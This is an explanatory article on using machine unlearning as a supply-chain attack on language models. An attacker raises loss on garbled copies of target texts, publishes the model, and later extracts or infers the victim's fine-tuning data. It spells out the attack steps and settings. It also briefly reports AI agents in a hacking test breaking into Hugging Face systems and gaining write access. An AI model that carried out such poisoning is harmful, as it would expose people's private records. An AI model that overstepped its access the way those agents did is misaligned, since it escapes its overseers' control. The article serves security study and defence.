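# Machine unlearning as an attack: tampering with a model so that later training leaks more private data

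## Background: fine-tuning, forgetting and leakage

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been part of its training. It exists mainly to protect people who ask a company to delete their data, since the company then has to remove the data's influence from its models as well as delete the data from its databases. Someone who releases models for others to build on can also use the procedure to do harm. In *Forget to Flourish*, Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a form of unlearning on openly available language models, then trained the altered models further on data that stood in for a victim's private files. In almost every setting they tried, the resulting models leaked more of that data than models built from the unaltered weights, and they predicted ordinary text about as well.

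### Loss, and how training lowers it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To score a whole text, one runs the model along it and notes, at each position, the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually follows. The loss at that position is −log *p*. It is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, about 0.7 if it gave one half, and 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. The loss on a text *x* of *T* tokens is the average over positions:

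$$L(\theta; x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and lower is better for both. Perplexity is a bit easier to picture. For example, a model that always spread its probability evenly over sixteen tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 16.

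Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss fastest, so training repeatedly takes a small step the other way, θ ← θ − η∇L, where η sets the size of the step. Before it produces probabilities, the model computes a raw score for each possible token, and training pushes the right token's score up in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. As Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) point out in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, training therefore changes the scores of badly predicted tokens a lot and hardly changes those of tokens that the model already predicts well.

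### Why developers start from someone else's weights

Language models are first pre-trained on general text, which is by far their largest round of training. Today's leading models are pre-trained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret* by the AI company Thinking Machines, and this can take several months, according to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026). Hardly any hospital or law firm can do that, but it can download a pre-trained model and fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a much smaller dataset of its own, such as discharge letters or contracts. Fine-tuning lowers the model's loss on that kind of text and makes the model useful for the job.

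People usually download models from the Hugging Face Hub, where any registered user can publish one. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than two million public models there in 2025, and theCUBE Research put the figure at 2.96 million by August 2026. The 200 most popular models account for nearly half of all downloads, so an upload from an unknown account will mostly go unnoticed. But unaffiliated developers' models made up 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Many of these developers compress, adapt and re-upload well-known base models, so a user who wants a smaller version of a famous model may well get it from a developer they don't know.

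Fine-tuning comes in several forms, and three of them matter here.

Full fine-tuning, the most direct method, updates every weight. It also needs the most memory and storage, because training stores a gradient for every weight and produces a complete new copy of the model.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the downloaded weights and trains a small addition to them (Hu, Shen and colleagues, *LoRA*, 2021). It replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, whereas *B* and *A* with an inner dimension of 16 together hold about 131,000. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Thinking Machines found that, when properly set up, LoRA does as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets.

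*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) goes further by rounding the frozen weights to 4 bits each, while keeping the small added matrices at a higher precision. It reduced the memory needed to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights from over 780 gigabytes to under 48, which fits on a single graphics processor.

LoRA and QLoRA keep the downloaded weights in the finished model, although QLoRA rounds them. Any changes someone made to those weights before release therefore remain as well, apart from the rounding.

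### Unlearning, and why the simplest kind destroys a model

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act give people the right to have their personal data deleted. *Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026) describes unlearning as an emerging tool for meeting such requests in generative AI, by removing the data from a model or suppressing it. Suppression differs from removal because a model that has stopped repeating a fact may still contain it. Developers also use unlearning on content they do not want in a product, such as copyrighted books or instructions for making weapons.

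*A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) defines unlearning as successful if the altered model is statistically indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch on the original training set without the texts to be forgotten. The definition compares distributions of models because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different weights.

Retraining from scratch meets this standard by construction, so it counts as exact unlearning, but it takes a lot of computation. SISA reduces the computation by splitting the training data into separate parts and training a submodel on each, so that a deletion request requires retraining only the submodel that used the deleted record. Approximate unlearning instead edits the existing weights directly. The edited model only resembles the retrained one, and the developer cannot measure how closely without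 doing the retraining they hoped to skip.

The simplest approximate method runs training backwards. Where gradient descent subtracts the gradient, gradient ascent adds it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta; D_f)$$

*D_f* is the set of texts to forget. With each step the model gives those texts a lower probability.

This does not match the definition above, because a model that had never trained on a text would have a moderate loss on it, while gradient ascent keeps raising the loss for as long as it runs. The update also works on text the model never trained on, so anyone who holds the weights can apply it to any text they choose, which an attacker needs to be able to do.

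Without a limit, the method wrecks the model. The loss −log *p* grows without bound as *p* approaches zero, so, as *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) explains, the procedure has no natural stopping point. In ordinary training, the factor 1 − *p* shrinks as the predictions improve, which lets the training settle. When training is reversed, this factor grows towards 1 as *p* falls, so the push is strongest when the model has already stopped predicting the text. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) reports a trial in which the loss on text that the model should have kept exploded within tens of steps, its utility score fell to zero and its output turned to noise. The damage reaches unrelated text because the model uses the same weights for all text. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) shows theoretically that in simple networks both the weights and the gradients can grow without bound.

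Gradient ascent may make a model forget only superficially. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites a proof by Mavrothalassitis and colleagues that in large networks, gradient ascent raises the loss on the chosen texts but leaves the model's internal representations of them largely intact.

An attacker who wants people to download and use the model cannot publish one that performs badly. Rashid and colleagues therefore use bounded unlearning, which keeps the loss on ordinary text below a set threshold.

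### Memorisation and two ways to exploit it

Fine-tuning a model on a hospital's notes should lower its loss on all such notes, including future ones. If the loss falls further on the training notes than on new notes from the same wards, the model has overfitted. The extra drop comes from memorisation, meaning that the weights now store details of particular notes, such as a name or an unusual phrase, as well as the general pattern.

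In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) observed this on real records. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on German discharge summaries from a set of about 26,000 at a Munich university hospital. The task was to write a follow-up plan, for which patients' names are irrelevant, and names appeared only in the input. Fine-tuning still greatly increased the probabilities the model gave to the names in those records. How often a name occurred explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often they could extract it, so removing duplicates would not reliably solve the problem.

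Membership inference means trying to find out whether a given text was in a model's training data. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model on the records of patients in its addiction programme, and an employer has obtained a job applicant's medical record. Even if the record does not mention addiction, the employer will know that the applicant was in the programme if they can establish that the record was in the fine-tuning set. Generally, the attacker computes a score for the text from the model's outputs and classifies it as a member if the score passes a cutoff.

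In data extraction, the attacker tries to recover text they do not yet have. Someone who knows that a company fine-tuned a model on its correspondence might type the opening words of an email, up to "you can reach me privately at", and let the model continue. If the model has memorised the email, the most likely continuation may be the real address. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that membership inference needs a complete candidate text, whereas extraction needs a long enough beginning and a way to tell a true completion from an invented one.

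Any count of extracted data includes some correct guesses, and a comparison with a model that never trained on the data shows how many. Szep and colleagues gave a fine-tuned model the words before a name and the name's first letter. It produced the right name 91 times, against 25 for the same model before fine-tuning, but each total covers only 15 distinct names. For a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, the count fell after fine-tuning, from 83 to 48. The original models had no access to these private records, so their correct answers must be good guesses from the context or from how common the names are.

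### Why loss alone is a poor test of membership

Training lowers the loss on members, so an obvious test is to classify every text with a low loss as a member. This test can misclassify texts because some are easier to predict than others, regardless of membership. A standard consent form has a low loss under almost any model, while a note full of rare drug names can have a high loss even after the model has trained on it.

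Members are harder to tell from non-members when both come from the same source, such as two piles of letters from one clinic, only one of which was used for training. Rashid and colleagues plotted the losses for such a case. Before fine-tuning, the two groups overlapped completely. Fine-tuning lowered the members' losses, but it also lowered the non-members', because the model had learned the style and vocabulary that both groups share. In an invented example, if the losses of individual letters range from 1.5 to 4.5, and fine-tuning lowers them by 0.8 for members and 0.6 for non-members, the difference that reveals membership is 0.2, which is small compared with the range of 3.

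An attacker can remove much of that spread by subtracting each text's loss under some other model, typically the pre-trained model before fine-tuning. In the example, this removes the difficulty of the individual letter and leaves 0.8 against 0.6. The separation is less clean for real texts, because the shared part of the drop also varies between them, but the gain can be large. Ilić and colleagues measured both scores by the probability that a random member looks more like a member than a random non-member does, where 0.5 is chance. For GPT-2, a small older model, fully fine-tuned on news articles, loss alone reached 0.74 and the comparison with the pre-trained model reached 0.96. On encyclopaedia text the improvement was smaller, from 0.73 to 0.81. They then reached 0.99 on news and 0.98 on encyclopaedia text with a score that uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction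 is wrong. Because of the factor 1 − *p*, training pushes hardest on badly predicted tokens, so a member text shows the clearest trace there.

These attacks work much less well on pre-training data. Duan and colleagues tested five membership attacks on models of up to 12 billion weights and found most results close to chance. Those models were trained for about one pass over an enormous corpus, which leaves little trace of any single document. Non-members also share text with the training data: in the Wikipedia portion, on average about a third of the seven-word sequences in a non-member also occurred there. Duan and colleagues traced some earlier reports of success to non-members that were more recent than the members, so the attacks were detecting differences in date and topic. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov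 and colleagues (2025) used an attack that needs far more computation, and its AUC still stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

Fine-tuning reverses those conditions, with few texts and often several passes over them, so a victim's private data is much more exposed than the web pages used in pretraining. The exposure depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. Using their best score and a cutoff that wrongly flags 1% of non-members, Ilić and colleagues identified 82.6% of members after full fine-tuning of GPT-2 on news articles, but only 1.5% after LoRA. LoRA's protection weakens as models grow, with the figures rising to 99.0% and 17.6% for Llama 2, which has 7 billion weights. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, also found that LoRA leads to far less memorisation than full fine-tuning.

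## What it means to control the forgetting step

A company that unlearns data at a customer's request chooses the texts, runs the update and keeps the resulting model. In the attack by Rashid and colleagues, an outsider chooses the texts and runs the update, then gives the model away. The attack has seven steps:

1. The attacker downloads a clean model with weights θ_pre.
2. The attacker makes garbled copies of some chosen texts and raises the model's loss on them by bounded unlearning. This gives the poisoned model θ_adv, which tends to overfit the original texts if it later trains on them.
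3. The attacker publishes the poisoned model.
4. The victim downloads it.
5. The victim fine-tunes it on a private dataset D_ft.
6. The victim lets other people query the fine-tuned model.
7. The attacker queries it, and uses the answers to infer membership or extract text.

The attacker fully controls step 2, choosing which texts to unlearn, how to garble them, how many updates to run and how much damage to ordinary text to accept. After publication, the victim decides what the private data contains, how to fine-tune and when to stop, so Rashid and colleagues tried the attack against full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies this kind of privacy poisoning as a supply-chain attack because the harm enters before fine-tuning starts. People who send a company hostile deletion requests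 have less control, since they choose the texts but the company runs the update.

A fine-tuned model leaks to some extent anyway, so a correct guess in step 7 does not show that the poisoning achieved anything. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *PreCurious*, an earlier attack that also works through a tampered pre-trained model, give a definition of success that fits here too. Run the same fine-tuning twice, once from the clean model and once from the poisoned one, and let the attacker guess membership both times. The attacker's advantage is

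$$\text{Adv} = 2\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - 1$$

which is 0 for coin-flipping and 1 for an attacker who is always right. The attack amplifies leakage if Adv(poisoned) − Adv(clean) is greater than zero. For example, someone who guesses right 75% of the time with the clean starting point and 85% with the poisoned one has gained 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

### The two games

Security researchers often define an attack as a game, with rules for what the attacker knows, what they may do and what counts as winning. Rashid and colleagues define two such games.

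In the membership game, the attacker starts with the clean model and a candidate set *D_c*. In the experiments, this set contained 500 members, which will be in the victim's private data *D_ft*, and 500 non-members, which will not. The attacker does not know which are which, and so makes the model unlearn garbled copies of them all. Once the victim has fine-tuned the model, the attacker can submit any text and get back the model's continuation and its loss on that text. The attacker must then decide whether each candidate was in *D_ft*. The attacker still has the clean model from step 1, and so can compare a text's loss under the two models without any extra access.

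In the extraction game, the attacker has only the opening of each text, by default the first 20%. The attacker adds an invented ending to each opening and makes the model unlearn the combined text. After the model is fine-tuned, the attacker prompts it with the opening alone and wins if it continues with the real ending. The attacker sees only the generated text, not the losses. Every opening comes from a text in the private data, so the game has no non-members and the attacker already knows part of each target.

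### How weak is the attacker?

Rashid and colleagues describe their attacker as weaker than those in earlier work and their threat model as more practical. This seems right as far as access goes, because the attacker never touches the victim's training data, does not need to know the fine-tuning method and never sees the final weights. Several earlier attacks need at least one of these.

The unlearning attack does require the attacker to know a lot, though. In *PreCurious*, the attacker has texts from the same distribution as the private data, but no exact record from it. Discharge letters from other hospitals might be enough. For the unlearning attack, they would need the victim's own letters, or at least the openings. Rashid and colleagues object that the *PreCurious* attacker must know which parts of the model the victim will train, but Liu and colleagues make this knowledge optional and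 use it in only one variant. It is therefore far from obvious which attack assumes the weaker attacker. That depends on whether exact records are harder to get than similar ones, as they usually would be for medical or legal files.

Membership inference always requires the candidate text, but an attacker who poisons the model must have that text before publishing the model. Take the employer who wants to know whether a job applicant was in a clinic's addiction programme. If the employer gets the applicant's record after the clinic has trained its model, the employer can still run ordinary membership inference but can no longer poison the model by unlearning a garbled copy of the record. The poisoning might also expose texts outside the candidate set, but the main experiments score the attack only on texts the attacker targeted.

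Some people have suitable texts in time. A newspaper has all its own articles, and may want to know whether another company is training on them. A former employee may have kept old emails. Openings can be easier to get than whole documents. For example, someone who knows a patient and has seen a clinic's letter template could write the first lines of a referral letter. However, 20% of a 300-word letter is 60 words, and the experiments gave the attacker the exact wording.

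The membership game also requires losses from the victim's model. A chatbot that shows users only its replies does not reveal the token probabilities needed to compute the loss. Liu and colleagues also assume that the attacker can query losses, and they call this assumption common. It fits a service that returns token probabilities, but many victims could withhold them. Withholding them would not stop the extraction attack, which uses only the replies.

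### Forgetting texts that the model never saw

The attacker's chosen texts are private, so in the intended use the clean model was probably never trained on them. Making the model forget them is then not unlearning by the usual definition. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) defines the data to be forgotten as a subset of the training data. The standard to match is a model retrained without that data, and if the data was never there, retraining gives the original model again, apart from the effects of chance. A perfect unlearning method would therefore leave the weights alone, while gradient ascent changes them. Even if a text was in the pre-training data, a randomly garbled copy of it almost certainly was not.

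The attack uses the unlearning procedure for a different purpose. Restricting access to unlearning software would not prevent it, because the attacker needs only ordinary training code with one sign reversed and a check on the loss for ordinary text. The attack also takes little computation. Rashid and colleagues' default settings are 32 texts per update and at most five passes, so an attacker with 1,000 candidates and one garbled copy of each runs at most 160 updates.

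### A dishonest contractor, and a model sold as clean

Suppose a clinic hires a contractor to handle its deletion requests. The contractor returns an altered model, and the clinic later fine-tunes it on new records. These steps match the attack, except that the contractor gives the model to the clinic instead of releasing it publicly. The contractor knows who the victim is and can expect the clinic to use the model. The clinic expects the weights to have changed, and a high loss on some patients' letters would look like successful deletion.

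The contractor will have difficulty finding letters worth stealing. The letters sent for deletion are poor targets, because the clinic should not train on them again. The contractor needs letters that will be in the next round of training. If the clinic retrains on its whole archive and has lent the contractor part of it to check that the model still works, the contractor already has those letters and can guess that they will be in the training data, so there is little left to learn from either game. The best targets would be letters that the contractor has only in part, such as copies that break off at the first blacked-out name. The attack cannot work if the clinic never fine-tunes the model again, because it depends on the altered weights affecting later training.

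In a more worrying variant, the attacker uploads a public model and claims to have removed personal data from it. The claim would appeal to organisations with sensitive data, which are the victims the attacker wants. They could hardly check it, because checking would require retraining the model, and a downloader normally does not have the training data. Unusually high losses on personal records would again seem to confirm the claim. Criminals have already used a privacy label as bait. According to Sina's *HuggingFace现山寨OpenAI模型项目，内含恶意木马* (2026), the security company HiddenLayer found a repository called "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" that imitated an OpenAI model and contained a trojan, a malicious program in disguise.

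### Could honest unlearning have the same effect by accident?

Honest developers also use gradient ascent, so they could conceivably make a model leak more of the data it learns afterwards. No study seems to have measured this. The closest research concerns data the model had learned before the gradient ascent.

Fu and colleagues trained image classifiers, retrained them from scratch without some of the images, and ran a membership attack on the remaining images before and after. On the TinyImageNet dataset, the attack recognised 72.3% of the remaining images as members before unlearning and 83.4% afterwards. On CIFAR-10, the figure rose from 80.3% to 90.9%. These figures include only correct hits, so they would also rise if the attack had begun to label more images as members, whether or not they were. Still, Fu and colleagues report greater exposure of the remaining data with all five unlearning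 methods they tested. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) finds that people who can query a model both before and after a deletion can compare the answers, which helps them infer whose data is still in it.

*Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) does cover later fine-tuning, but the data that leaks is the forgotten data. Fine-tuning an unlearned model could bring that data back, and this typically worked best when the new training included some of the forgotten texts.

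There is little reason to expect exact unlearning to increase later leakage by accident, because retraining never pushes up the loss on the deleted texts. It produces an ordinary model that has not seen certain records. An accidental increase seems possible with gradient ascent, especially if the new data resembles the deleted data, as when a clinic unlearns one patient's letters and then trains on other letters with the same template. But it would probably be much smaller than the increase from an attack, because the attacker unlearns near-copies of the exact texts that the victim will train on, while an honest developer should not be training on deleted texts again.

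It would be fairly easy to test whether ordinary unlearning makes later fine-tuning leak more. One could fine-tune three models on the same new records: the original, a version unlearned by gradient ascent, and a version retrained without the deleted data. One could then run the same membership attack on all three. If the unlearned model leaked more than the others, anyone with query access could exploit this without tampering with anything.

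### Getting the model to a victim

Rashid and colleagues present their study as a warning to people who download models from unverified sources. Liu and colleagues describe three ways that even someone who wants a well-known model could get a poisoned one. The victim could mistype the model's name; the attacker could register a package under the legitimate name with a higher version number, which some tools would install automatically; or the attacker could break into the repository and replace the real model.

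Attackers already use look-alike models, and people download them. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories on the Hugging Face Hub posing as small test versions of Qwen2, a Chinese open model. The most popular had 28,412 downloads by October 28, 2026. It contained a script that installed cryptocurrency-mining software, and no model. The hub's automatic scanners missed it. After the first accounts were gone, 19 more repositories appeared within days. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that in November an account published a fake "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" that stole login credentials. Hugging Face disabled it the same day, and the researchers who found it saw no sign of real victims.

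Breaking into the hub itself is harder but plausible. In July 2026, AI agents got into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that they had tampered with public models. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post, traces the agents to an OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities. They seem to have been looking for solutions to the test. The post adds that they obtained write permissions, though Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in the software it shipped.

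None of these incidents involved weights altered to leak fine-tuning data, and there seems to be no public report of such a model in the wild. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because current searches target other kinds of attack. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub on November 26, 2026 and found five malicious ones, which carried hidden instructions or an attached program. Düzgün's tool for cleaning such files does not change the weights, so it would not remove this kind of poisoning. Removing a model from the hub also does not remove every copy. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29, but that one of the files was still available from Ollama, another source of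 models.

A more likely reason for the lack of cases is that criminals have easier options. The person behind the fake Qwen2 models made about $5,000, by Pluto Security's estimate, from users who only loaded them. A program running on a victim's server can also copy private files directly. An attacker who poisons a model by unlearning gains only if the victim fine-tunes it on data that includes texts the attacker already has at least in part, and then lets the attacker query the fine-tuned model. Most downloads of a public model would not meet these conditions.

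The attack makes more sense against a specific target that is careful about software. Loading only a model's weights and refusing to run any code that comes with them would have protected an organisation from the fake Qwen2 models, but it doesn't protect against poisoned weights. Liu and colleagues describe a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its patients' records and gives other hospitals access to it. Someone who had supplied the original model and had a login at one of the other hospitals would be well placed to carry out the attack, provided they also had some of the records, or their openings, before handing over the model.

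## How unlearning noisy copies makes later training leak more

Rashid and colleagues got the idea for their attack from data augmentation, a common way to reduce overfitting. A developer with little training data makes noisy copies of each example, say with a few words swapped or deleted, and trains on the copies as well as the originals. Memorising the exact wording of one version then helps less with the others. Rashid and colleagues reasoned that unlearning noisy copies should have the opposite effect and increase overfitting.

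In the experiments, the fine-tuned models did overfit more. But the reasoning is a weak explanation of that result, and other explanations fit about as well.

### From augmentation to unlearning

The argument makes four claims:

1. A model that overfits its fine-tuning data is easier to attack with membership inference.
2. Training on noisy copies along with the originals reduces overfitting.
3. Unlearning noisy copies before fine-tuning does the opposite, so the model overfits the originals more.
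4. The extra overfitting affects members and largely spares non-members, even though the attacker unlearned noisy copies of both.

Rashid and colleagues cite earlier studies for the claims about overfitting and augmentation. They call extending these claims to unlearning intuitive and support that step only with their own experiments. Those experiments are also their only evidence that the effect differs between members and non-members.

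Few dispute that overfitting helps membership inference, but the evidence on noisy copies is more limited. *EDA* (Wei and Zou, 2019) tested them on small neural networks that classified sentences, for example as favourable or unfavourable reviews. It made the copies by replacing, inserting, swapping and deleting words in the training sentences. Adding them raised accuracy by an average of 3.0 percentage points with 500 training sentences and 0.8 points with the full datasets.

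Wei and Zou warn that the gains may be negligible for pre-trained models, the only kind relevant to this attack. Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020), in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, tried the same edits on three pre-trained models and six datasets and found no consistent improvement, even with little training data. Classification also differs from language modelling. A favourable review is still favourable after it is garbled, so a classifier learns the right label from it, whereas a language model trained on a garbled sentence learns to predict the garbling.

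*Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024), a study of other attacks through tampered pre-trained models, provides some more direct evidence. In one experiment, a small language model was fine-tuned while random noise was added to its internal representation of each word. For a clean model, the noise lowered the probability that an attack would rank a random member above a random non-member from 0.86 to 0.83. So noise during fine-tuning can reduce leakage from a language model, though it did so only slightly here.

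Results for image classifiers are mixed. In *Membership-Doctor* (2022), an attack was right 97.5% of the time against a model trained without augmentation and 71.0% against one trained on randomly altered images, even though the attacker took the alterations into account. But according to *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* (2020), an attacker who scores all the altered copies of an image together sometimes does better against an augmented model than earlier attacks did against an unaugmented one. So reducing overfitting does not always reduce leakage if the attacker knows how the developer altered the data.

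The biggest gap in the argument is the move from training to unlearning. Augmentation works because the model sees the copies and the originals during the same training. In the attack, the unlearning is over before the victim starts training, and the victim then trains on the originals alone, as they would with a clean model. The attacker has changed only the starting weights, so the argument needs a reason to think the effect of that change can last through the victim's training.

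### A bad start can survive later training

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, showed that, at least in image classifiers, a network's starting weights can lead training to a solution that fits the training data but generalises poorly. They copied each training image several times, blanked out random pixels in the copies and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network on these copies until it had memorised them, then trained it on the original images with the correct labels.

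On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a network with an ordinary random start and one with the bad start both learned the correct label for every training image. On the test images, the first reached 84.8% accuracy and the second only 56.0%. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) reports 48% with a similar recipe. Training moved the weights by about 0.9 times their final size from the random start but by only about 0.2 times from the bad one, correcting the bad model just enough to fit the training labels.

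This is similar to the unlearning attack. Training a network to label a picture of a dog as a truck lowers the probability of "dog", which raises the loss on the correct label, much as gradient ascent would. In both cases, the victim starts with a model that someone has made worse on noisy copies of the data it will be trained on next.

The comparison calls for caution for two reasons. The spoiled image models were useless before the second round of training, so nobody would have downloaded them. Common training methods also repaired most of the damage. When Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas used random crops and flips in the second round, accuracy after the bad start rose to 89.4%. Momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, brought it to 89.0%. With crops, flips and a penalty on large weights, the bad start lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. Developers normally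 fine-tune language models with an optimiser that includes a form of momentum, so it isn't obvious that the effect should carry over.

### The bounded update

The attacker raises the loss on the noisy copies by gradient ascent, subject to a limit:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta; D_c') \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta'; D^*) \le B$$

*D_c′* is the set of noisy copies of the candidates. *D\** is a sample of ordinary text. Rashid and colleagues used 500 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *B* is the highest loss on that sample that the attacker will accept. For example, if the clean model has a perplexity of 10 on ordinary text and the attacker will accept 10.5, the loss can rise from 2.30 to 2.35. Rashid and colleagues do not give the value of *B* or describe how they enforce it. The simplest way would be to measure the loss on *D\** after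 each update and stop before it passes *B*.

The limit protects performance only on the kind of text in *D\**. If *D\** is a sample of Wikipedia passages, the loss on discharge letters could rise considerably without violating the limit.

The unlearning is also very light. Its step size η was 10⁻⁶, a twentieth of the step size in full fine-tuning. The attacker makes at most 160 updates, while a victim who trains on 20,000 texts for five passes makes 3,125, with both using 32 texts per update. It is rather surprising that such a small change still matters after so much training.

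### What the attacker unlearns

For membership inference, the attacker garbles either the characters or the words of each candidate. To garble characters, the attacker inserts, deletes and swaps 10% of them by default, so "The patient reports chest pain" might become "The patietn reprts chest pain". To garble words, the attacker inserts, deletes and replaces 30% of them by default, which might give "The patient window chest slowly pain".

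Rashid and colleagues varied the amount of noise. Changing characters worked best at 30%, and the attack weakened beyond that. Changing words grew more effective up to 50%, though the fine-tuned model then predicted ordinary validation text less well. They say the attack weakens at high noise levels because a badly garbled copy no longer resembles its original.

However, 30% is already a lot of noise. If each character has a 30% chance of changing, only about one five-letter word in six survives intact, which makes it hard to say what the model is forgetting. Gradient ascent makes the original word less likely where it survives, but where noise has replaced it, gradient ascent makes the noise less likely and leaves more probability for everything else, including the original word. Because of the factor 1 − *p*, gradient ascent acts most strongly on tokens the model did not expect, which are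 mostly noise.

Unlearning a noisy copy could therefore raise the loss on the original, barely change it, or lower it. The noise may matter, since perplexity on validation text fell as the noise level rose to 30%. Rashid and colleagues suggest that unlearning noisy text may improve a model somewhat, which makes sense because a model that assigns less probability to garbled text would predict clean text better.

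For extraction, the attacker's invented endings are 15 to 20 tokens long and are either random words or whatever the clean model writes when given the opening.

Suppose an email contains "you can reach me privately at" followed by an address, and the clean model writes "my office number" as the noisy copy's ending. Unlearning that copy makes "my office number" less likely after the opening. When the victim later trains on the email, the real address should more easily become the most probable continuation, which is what the attacker asks for. (By default, the attacker uses beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step.) Random words were never likely continuations, so suppressing them should help less. In the experiments, attacks with random endings extracted fewer texts than attacks with model-written ones, except in one setting where neither extracted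 any.

Rashid and colleagues do not offer this explanation. It does not involve data augmentation, so the extraction attack and the membership attack may well work for different reasons.

### Three ways to score a candidate

After the victim fine-tunes the model, the attacker in the membership game computes a score for each candidate *x*. *L_ft(x)* is the loss under the victim's model, and *L_pre(x)* is the loss under the clean model.

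The plain loss score classifies *x* as a member if *L_ft(x)* is below a cutoff. It needs nothing except the query.

To compute the auxiliary-text score, the attacker needs texts that they are confident are not in the private data. Rashid and colleagues used 500. The attacker unlearns these texts along with the noisy copies, then measures the loss on each after fine-tuning. The score is the candidate's percentile rank, the share of auxiliary texts with an equal or lower loss. If only ten of the 500 have a loss as low as the candidate's, its rank is 2%, and it is probably a member.

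The clean-model score classifies *x* as a member if

$$\lvert L_{ft}(x) - L_{pre}(x) \rvert \ge \tau$$

where τ is again a cutoff.

Apart from ties, the auxiliary-text score orders candidates the same way as plain loss on the same model, because a candidate with a lower loss never has a higher percentile rank. If the attacker does better with this score, it is probably because unlearning 500 more texts changed the model or because the two runs differed by chance.

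The clean-model score also doesn't show whether the loss rose or fell. A non-member whose loss rises from 3.0 to 3.9 gets the same score as a member whose loss falls from 3.0 to 2.1. In *PreCurious*, Liu and colleagues subtract one loss from the other and keep the sign, so only a fall counts as evidence of membership. This seems better, especially if unlearning leaves some non-members with a higher loss than under the clean model.

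### What the loss histograms show

The main evidence that unlearning increases overfitting is in the plot that shows how hard it is to tell members from non-members after ordinary fine-tuning. Members' losses ended lower when fine-tuning started from a poisoned model than from a clean one, and the gap between their losses and non-members' losses grew.

In this case, the victim's model fits its training texts more closely, and the attacker gets a clearer signal. The plot supports the claim that members and non-members differ after fine-tuning. It doesn't show why, partly because it leaves out the poisoned model before fine-tuning. Rashid and colleagues write that the poisoned model has a high loss on the noisy copies, but the victim trains on the originals, and the plot doesn't include the starting losses for those. The competing explanations differ mostly on what those losses are.

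### A toy case

The following illustration, invented for the purpose, shows how unlearning two texts can separate them even if the attacker treats them exactly alike.

A linear model has three weights and predicts a number by multiplying each weight by the matching feature and adding the results. The correct answer is always 1. The member has features (1, 1, 0) and the non-member has features (1, 0, 1). The first feature, which they share, stands for the clinic's letter template, and the other two stand for details of individual patients. The weights start at zero. A training step on a text adds a small multiple of (1 − prediction) times the text's features to the weights, and an unlearning step subtracts it.

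Without an attack, the victim trains on the member until the prediction is exactly 1, which leaves the weights at (0.5, 0.5, 0). The model then predicts 0.5 for the non-member, a squared error of 0.25.

If the attacker first takes one unlearning step of size 0.1 on both texts, the weights become (−0.2, −0.1, −0.1), and the prediction for each text falls from 0 to −0.3. The victim again trains on the member until its prediction is 1, which raises it by 1.3. The non-member shares half of the member's features, so its prediction rises by half as much, from −0.3 to 0.35, and its squared error is now 0.42. An ordinary training step of the same size on both texts moves the weights in the other direction and has the opposite effect.

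| First step, on both texts | Weights after that step | Weights after fitting the member | Member's error | Non-member's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Unlearning, 0.1 | (−0.2, −0.1, −0.1) | (0.45, 0.55, −0.1) | 0 | 0.42 |
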